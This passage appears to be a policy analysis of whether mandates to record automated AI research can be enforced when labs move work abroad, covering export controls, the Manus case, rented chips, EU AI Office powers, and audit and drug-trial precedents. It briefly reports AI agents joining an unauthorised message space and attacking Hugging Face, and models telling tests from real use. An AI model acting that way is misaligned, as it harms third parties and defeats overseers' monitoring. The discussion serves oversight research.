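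China's draft export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for settings such as defence. The restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

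For relocation, the most important distinction is between moving a model and selling access to it. China's draft rules cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They also exempt technology already published in open-source releases or papers. Under these rules, a Chinese lab could serve customers in Brazil from Hangzhou without a licence, but might need one to run the same model in a data centre in Singapore. The EU's rules have the reverse effect because selling a model triggers them, wherever the lab moves.

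The list is still a draft, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. The state therefore learns of a company's plans to send technology abroad beforehand. Neither the EU nor any US state requires such notice for AI research. However, the registration concerns the transfer, and nothing in these accounts of the draft would make a company record how it did the research.

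### Manus

Manus, which makes AI agents, shows how far a home state can reach after a company leaves. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus launched its agent in March 2025, then became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China that summer, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In late December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

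Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after Meta's $2bn purchase of Manus was announced. Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In the spring of 2026 the authorities blocked the purchase on national security grounds and ordered the companies to undo it, although Meta is American and Manus was in Singapore.

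Meta and Manus complied when China blocked Meta's $2 billion acquisition of Manus. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August, Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had generated since the acquisition. The founders then took back control, but the ownership is unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports discussions about making the Chinese technology company Tencent Manus's largest shareholder.

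Changing its nationality did not free Manus from China, at least when it came to a sale, though it is less clear why. Beijing may have had leverage over the founders or over any technology still in China. It may also have had leverage over Meta, which earns a lot from Chinese companies that advertise abroad. Companies could ignore the same order from a government without such ties.

The case is less informative about research, because Beijing stopped a sale and did not force Manus to move back or open its files. Manus also had little to move, since at launch it built agents on other companies' models and did not train frontier models itself. A frontier lab would take longer to leave and would give its home state more warning. California could not have done what Beijing did, because a US state has no power to block a sale on national security grounds. The US federal government can review foreign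 purchases of American companies, and the president can block them, so a lab that tried to leave by selling itself to a foreign buyer would need Washington's approval.

### Moving the work and leaving the company

Chinese labs are now the best example of research moving abroad while the researchers stay at home. US controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese lab can rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. Epoch AI noted in April that US rules generally permitted this, subject to checks on the customer and the use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If smuggled chips were a third of China's computing at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's median implies, the total then was about 2 million,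 and this year's rented capacity would add half as much again. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources and dates.

Governments can respond, but slowly. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August a US agency was studying how these rentals work, after the success of Kimi K3 drew attention to them. By November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), the Commerce Department was preparing a rule, and Chinese firms were rushing to reserve foreign capacity before it took effect. The article stresses that Reuters relied on three unnamed people and that the rule was not final. Still, the rush is what one would expect when a rule is announced long in advance. If California gave labs a year's notice of a research-records rule that applied only to computing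 in the state, Calder would have a year to rent elsewhere.

For a legibility mandate, the choice of trigger decides how much this matters.

| What Calder moves | Main obstacle | Does a rule on companies based in California still apply? | Does a rule on work done in California still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters only | Tax, shareholders, government customers | Probably not | Yes, while the researchers stay |
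| Researchers only | Staff who refuse to go | Yes | Only to work that remains |
| Computing only | Chips, power, contracts | Yes | Yes, if directing the agents counts as work |
| Selected experiments | Very little | Yes | Unclear |

Calder's cheapest option is in the last row. A rule that applies to companies is the hardest to avoid this way, because a company based in California is still based there wherever it runs its experiments. However, *Ross* left open how far a state may regulate out-of-state work on that basis.

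### Whether AI agents make research easier to move

The fear that automation will loosen labs' ties to any one place is an inference, and nobody has measured the effect. If agents do a growing share of the research and can run wherever there are chips, that share can be done in countries that require no records.

The Chinese rentals support part of this. They show that a lab can do serious work on machines in another country while its staff stay at home, even without much automation. Agents make this easier because they can start the next experiment overnight without an engineer near the site or in the same time zone.

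Automating research would make any single experiment easier to send abroad, but only to places that have the chips, and about three-quarters of frontier computing is in the United States. When research depended on people, a government could attract it with visas, salaries and a good university. If it depends mostly on computing, a country needs power, capital and probably a supply of American chips, and very few have enough of all three to host a frontier lab. Automation would therefore tie a lab's research as a whole more tightly to the countries with the data centres.

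The labs' staff have not moved either. OpenAI's September figures showed agents doing very little high-level planning, which implies that people still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Those people are mostly in California or London, where a rule could reach them. If agents took over planning too, staff would tie the labs to these places less, leaving only the headquarters and data centres.

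Security is also a reason for labs to be more reluctant to move research that uses their best models. To run its agents in the Gulf, Calder has to put a copy of model A there, and model A may be the company's most valuable asset. Small experiments on small models carry much less risk. So the inference seems right for small experiments that do not need the best model, but much less convincing for the research that matters most for a mandate, in which a lab's strongest in-house model designs its successor.

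This could change by 2031 if Europe and the Gulf build the data centers they have announced. A lab with several gigawatts of computing capacity on each of three continents could move its most important work between them in an afternoon.

### How long a lead would last

Even if no lab moves anything, a mandate could let rivals it does not cover take the lead, depending on how far behind they are.

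The online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts how many months after a closed model each open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, reaches the same score on a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind. The gap has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, the latter for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The figures vary with the date and the test. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months between January and May on its general index. On cybersecurity, its *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

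Open-weight models stand in for Chinese models here, since the leading ones are Chinese. In an earlier direct comparison, which Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited in testimony to a House committee, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. All of these figures compare released models. American labs use their best models in-house for weeks before release, so their true lead is probably longer, unless Chinese labs hold back their own for just as long.

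Suppose Calder is three months ahead, meaning that its rival would need three months to reach Calder's present level. In the earlier example, record-keeping meant that Calder took six months to double its research capability while the rival took five. Calder therefore makes five-sixths as much progress each month as its rival and loses a sixth of a month of its lead, so the lead is gone after 18 months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / *s* months, where *s* is the fraction by which Calder's pace falls short of the rival's.

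| Invented mandate | Pace lost | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | 2% | 150 months | 300 months |
| Records that take some staff time | One-sixth | 18 months | 36 months |
| A person must understand every change | 50% | 6 months | 12 months |

The percentages are assumptions, but the last one is not extreme. It matches the earlier case in which extra human approval raised the share of work done by people from 5% to 10% and halved the lab's top speed. If only one country imposed such a mandate, its labs could lose first place within a year. Simple logging would make almost no difference over any period policymakers can plan for.

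The calculation assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on Calder's, which is doubtful. Chinese labs train partly on the outputs of American models (distillation). In the newsletter *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the commentator Parekh (2026) lists distillation as one of three supports for Chinese progress, along with smuggled and rented chips. If Calder slows down, a rival that copies from it has less to copy. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying, and that half slows in step with Calder's, the lead would last twice as long.

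Catching up is also easier than staying ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead because it has about ten times China's computing power. The ratio is nearer seven by Epoch AI's figures for each country's share, and rented chips narrow it further. Money is another limit. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. A rival with less computing power and money might catch up with a slowed Calder but be unable to go much faster itself.

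The lead can also grow for reasons unrelated to a mandate. Parekh thinks America's November measures against smuggling, rentals and distillation could extend it from between three and six months to nine. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to computing, which would suit its commercial interests as well as its stated aims. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list on the blog Noahpinion, pairs measures to extend the lead with measures to give government more visibility into automated AI research, on the reasoning that a longer lead gives more time to manage the risks. Three extra months of lead would offset 18 more months of the middle mandate in the table.

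This reasoning applies best to a US federal rule, because the labs it would cover are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead. Under a California rule that covered only companies based in the state, labs could also lose ground to American rivals elsewhere, some of which may be weeks rather than months behind. The burden of an EU rule on research done in Europe would fall on European labs, which have no lead to give up.

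## Whether records made abroad can be demanded and checked

Even if a law covers research in another country, the regulator may learn nothing about it. Suppose a court accepts that the EU AI Act covers Calder's model A, and the AI Office asks for the records of the 4,000 experiments, which are on servers in California and Texas. The Office will see only what Calder sends, and it can't easily tell a complete set from one with 80 awkward experiments missing.

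The regulator therefore needs a way to make a foreign company hand over its records and a way to check whether they are true. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and company accounts have dealt with the same problem for decades.

### What the AI Office can ask for

The Act gives the Commission increasingly strong powers. Article 91 lets it ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires, and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model.

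The EU already requires some documents to be kept in Europe. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after release. That copy describes the finished model, so records of the research behind it stay abroad.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out the evaluation procedure, allows evaluators access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure at every level open to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would track what the evaluators do, so that the provider can't learn the tests.

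Testing a model does not give an evaluator access to its developer's records. An evaluator could question model B for weeks without learning which experiments Calder ran before choosing its training method. Testing is also becoming a less reliable substitute for records because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models more often distinguish a test from real use.

### If Calder refuses

If Calder refused to give the AI Office the research records behind model B, which it sells in Europe, it would probably argue that the Office does not need records of 4,000 experiments to decide whether the model complies. If the Office disagreed, it could fine Calder for the refusal without proving any other breach. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

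Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that a fine of 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. For a lab with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Even a large fine may cost a company less than producing the records. In the earlier worked example, documenting all of Calder's research cost 8. If Calder's worldwide turnover were 100, the maximum fine would be 3. Repeated fines would add up, but only losing the EU market, worth 12, would clearly cost Calder more than complying.

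The Commission can threaten that loss, though not quickly. Its procedural rules allow an interim order keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is a preliminary case that the provider broke the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Missing research records would not show such a risk by themselves. The Office would need other evidence that model B was dangerous, and the missing records might have been the best source of that evidence.

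Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a lab's premises. The Commission can do so in competition cases, but only within the EU. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so the Commission would have to collect any fine from what Calder owns or earns in Europe.

One possible route is through an American court, because a federal statute lets US judges order a company to produce evidence for use before a foreign or international tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), which arose from a Commission competition case, the Supreme Court held that the Commission could count as such a tribunal but left judges free to refuse. The federal court in California then refused. The Commission had told the Supreme Court that it did not want the help, so a request from the Commission itself might have a better chance. Nobody has tried this route under the AI Act.

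California would have a much easier time with the same company. An American court can order a company under its jurisdiction to produce documents the company controls, including those on a server in the Gulf. Regulators have the most difficulty when their only leverage over a lab is through its customers.

### The people who would do the checking

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September *New York Times* article that counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit. Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

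Christoph also looks at how the Commission enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect. Its first fine, €120 million against X, came in December 2025, two years after those proceedings began, and a frontier lab could train several generations of models in that time.

The Office also has sources other than the labs' own submissions. Mätzler reports that it has opened a tool for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build products on someone else's model. Those companies can report a faulty model or missing documentation, but they know little about the lab's research. A lab employee in San Francisco might know a great deal, but California's whistleblower protections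 cover reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, and do not mention regulators in Brussels.

Even an honest and complete answer might leave out what matters. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety depends on judgements such as when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result, and that labs do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing how labs make them. She adds that access has to come first, and mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier labs. This would be easy to arrange in Paris, but in California it would need the company's agreement and probably the US government's tolerance.

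### Foreign drug trials

Drug companies often test medicines abroad, where they may find patients sooner and pay less. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over a hospital in another country, but it decides whether the drug can be sold in the United States. Since 2008 its rules have let companies rely on a foreign trial that the agency did not authorise beforehand, provided the trial was well designed and followed good clinical practice, an international standard for protecting patients and recording results. FDA inspectors must also be able to check the data on site if they think it necessary.

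The US health department's inspector general reported in 2010 that 80% of the drug applications approved in the 2008 financial year contained data from foreign trials. The Food and Drug Administration had inspected only 0.7% of the foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9% of the domestic ones.

Even a rare inspection can be expensive for the companies involved. In 2015 FDA inspectors at Semler Research Centre, a contract laboratory in Bangalore, found that study participants' samples had been swapped and manipulated. The agency told the drug companies that had relied on Semler to repeat the studies elsewhere. It could do this without proving that any drug was harmful, because companies seeking approval must supply data the agency can trust.

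### Laboratory safety data

A chemical company selling a pesticide in ten countries might once have had to repeat the same animal tests for each one. In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories used agreed test methods and followed the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. Under a 1989 decision, each government inspects its own laboratories, and officials from other countries review how well it does so.

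Good laboratory practice is close to a legibility mandate for research. Each study needs a written plan and a named director who answers for it. The laboratory archives the original observations as well as the final report, so that others can reconstruct the work. It also keeps a master schedule of its studies, so an inspector can choose one that the laboratory would prefer not to show.

The OECD estimates that its Mutual Acceptance of Data system saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year. Several non-members have joined, including India, Brazil and Singapore, but China has not. The system's inspections check that a laboratory did what its records describe, but not whether it chose the right test. Inspections of AI research records would have the same limit.

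### Chinese audit papers

In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. Chinese audit firms would not show the board their working papers, the evidence behind an audit, because Chinese authorities did not permit it and the firms feared breaking state secrets law. The companies they audited kept trading in New York. In 2015 four Chinese firms paid $500,000 each to settle a related case over withheld papers, but regular inspections still did not begin.

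In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act required US trading in a company's shares to stop if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 Chinese companies were at risk.

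In August 2022 Beijing signed an agreement with the board that let its inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and interview staff. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. After a 20-year wait, the board found faults in seven of the eight serious enough that, in its view, the auditor had lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion.

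The threat also led five state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, to announce two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

### Something valuable to withhold

The drug and audit regulators got access because they controlled something companies badly wanted. In the laboratory system, a company that used data from an uninspected laboratory could lose the right to have the data accepted abroad and might have to pay to repeat the tests.

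The EU controls access to its market, but under the AI Act a lab can put its model on sale first, and the Commission must then justify removing it. Drug makers need approval before they can sell. Legislators could require the same of AI by keeping a model off the market until its developer showed that inspectors could examine the research behind it. The lab would then lose money during any delay, which is a much stronger incentive than a fine years later.

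American lawmakers also made the audit threat hard to negotiate away by writing a fixed number of years into the law. The AI Office has to choose whether to act each time, and both Washington and European industry can lobby it. To set a fixed deadline for AI, legislators would have to accept that they might one day remove a popular model from Europe.

None of this works on a lab that sells nothing in the jurisdiction. Calder could also leave the market, as PetroChina did, if its secrets seemed worth more than access. The labs with the most sensitive research might be the most likely to leave.

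### A right to inspect

Inspectors of trials, laboratories and audits can look at the original evidence. Because they choose what to examine, they can learn a lot from a small sample. If Calder had falsified the records of 80 of its 4,000 experiments, an inspector who checked 100 at random would pick at least one falsified record about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). Recognizing that the record was false would be harder, but a company could not count on escaping notice.

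The calculation works only if all 4,000 experiments are on the list. If Calder had deleted 80 of them, the inspector would sample from the other 3,920 and find nothing wrong. Laboratories have the master schedule to guard against this. AI labs have no duty to keep an equivalent, nor any agreed definition of an experiment. The "contribution" that Bodkin and colleagues propose could be a starting point, since each one has somebody who must answer for the work.

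Even willing labs are hard to inspect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated. *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language article in Perspektif, reports that they found about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message space and about 700 had played some part in the attack. The researchers covered only a limited period, and there was too much data for them to identify everything the agents did. A regulator would face the same difficulty with a lab that did not want to help.

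Staffing makes this worse. The American audit board needed more than 30 people, nearly as many as work in the AI Office's whole evaluation unit, to examine eight audits. The Office would have to rely heavily on AI tools and outside experts. Unlike hospital inspectors, though, its staff could examine records without travelling, because research logs are digital and a lab could give Brussels remote access.

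### The host state's consent

A company can usually send its own documents abroad without asking its government, so government consent matters most when inspectors want to visit or local law forbids disclosure. Host governments have mostly let American inspectors in for drug trials. The OECD system builds in consent by having each state inspect its own laboratories. The audit board could not get the access it needed in China until Beijing agreed.

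The AI Office does not have the consent of either country that matters most. According to Uuk, President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and the US government opposes international regulation as bad for innovation. In December 2025, weeks after the fine against X, the United States retaliated over EU technology law by barring Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. It might treat a European inspection team in San Francisco as a provocation, although an American lab could still accept one voluntarily.

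China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office asked a lab in Hangzhou for its research logs, the lab, like the Chinese auditors, could face a penalty in one jurisdiction for refusing and in another for complying.

### The case for joint rules

Because of these difficulties, many governments think only joint rules will work. If the states that host the labs agreed on one standard, each could inspect the labs on its own territory and share the results. A lab would keep one set of records instead of several, which would reduce the burden of complying with legibility rules. It would also gain less by moving, and its rivals would face the same requirements.

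The audit case is partly an exception. The United States got access by acting alone, though it still needed an agreement with Beijing. That suggests a country with a large market that is willing to lose the companies can force a host state to negotiate. This approach does not help a small country or a regulator facing a more powerful host.

Leaders have made several attempts at joint rules since September. The earliest is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched at the UN on 21 September. It asks companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Four days after the launch, Perspektif counted 26 countries supporting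 the call, not including the United States, China or the UK, and stressed that it is not binding.

The supporters include the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Ireland, all places where a lab might put computers or staff if it moved its research. If those governments acted on the call, Calder would have fewer places to hide its work, although its headquarters and most of its chips would still be in a country that had not signed.

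The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports promises of shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The French group CeSIA replied that the call is weak. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign.

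Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to agree a global framework within a year, with independent oversight. A week later British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the UK will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had already reported after the Paris meeting that the UK wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

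| Initiative | Who is in it | Who is outside | Closest it comes to in-house research | Research records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 26 countries by 25 September | United States, China, UK | Testing before deployment, and a body to enable verification | Not mentioned |
| Paris Call | Six governments, ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No duty among the reported promises |
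| UN framework | An appeal to all members | No text to join yet | Independent oversight | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact | A British proposal for the G20 | No text to join yet | Human oversight and independent checks | Not in the published aims |

None of the four includes a duty to record in-house research. The Finnish and Norwegian text could cover in-house models if "deployment" included use inside the company, but it does not define the word. Burnham's motive comes closest to supporting such a duty, since he warned of a point at which AI improves itself without human direction. If governments took that warning literally, a compact on human oversight could hardly avoid covering in-house research.

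The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, accepting that managing the risks of advanced models needs international cooperation, but the declaration created no inspectors. The promises companies made at the Seoul summit the following year were voluntary.

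Smaller technical agreements may matter more for records. The UK and Norway agreed on 12 November to share practice on testing and evaluation, though the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no rights or obligations. Christoph describes an international network of AI evaluation bodies, including those of the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea, which is working on shared methods and documentation standards. The OECD laboratory system began in a similar way. Governments first agreed how to run and record a test and added mutual inspection eight years later, whereas Guterres has asked for a framework in one year.

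### Computing as a lever

Some researchers propose checking AI research through the computers it runs on. Most frontier labs rent at least part of their computing power, so their suppliers already hold a second record of what they used. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud companies to identify their customers, keep records for regulators, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules.

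This would help with the missing 80 experiments. Suppose Calder's suppliers billed it for 100 units of research computing in a quarter, and its logs accounted for 70. An inspector could ask about the other 30 without knowing what they were used for. Accountants check a company's books against its bank statements in the same way.

The bill shows how much computing Calder used, but not what it was for. Calder could say the 30 units went to failed runs or to answering customers' questions. The 80 deleted experiments might also have been too small to visibly change the total. A supplier could look more closely at what its customer was running, but suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they would learn a competitor's secrets.

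Existing thresholds also measure the wrong thing for automated research. Ansari finds that the computing thresholds in the EU Act, a revoked US executive order and British practice all depend on training and impose no duties based on inference, the running of a trained model. Model A's agents use inference every time they plan an experiment or read a result, so a lab could run them around the clock without approaching a new threshold.

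Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use, and finds that companies already use the basic technology for 15 of them. The ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Such controls also do little to restrict open-weight models on privately owned machines. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five the same rating.

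The United States also has more leverage than the EU over records made abroad. It hosts most frontier computing and controls chip exports, so it could require foreign data centres to report how labs use American chips, including for Calder's work in the Gulf. The EU hosts too little computing to do the same. It does have ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, but using ASML to obtain records would be clumsy, because Europe would have to threaten chipmakers in Taiwan to see the records of a lab in California.

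If a lab owns its data centres, an inspector has no outside supplier's bill to compare with the lab's logs. Google and Meta do much of their work in their own data centres, so this check would be weakest at two of the companies with the most computing power.
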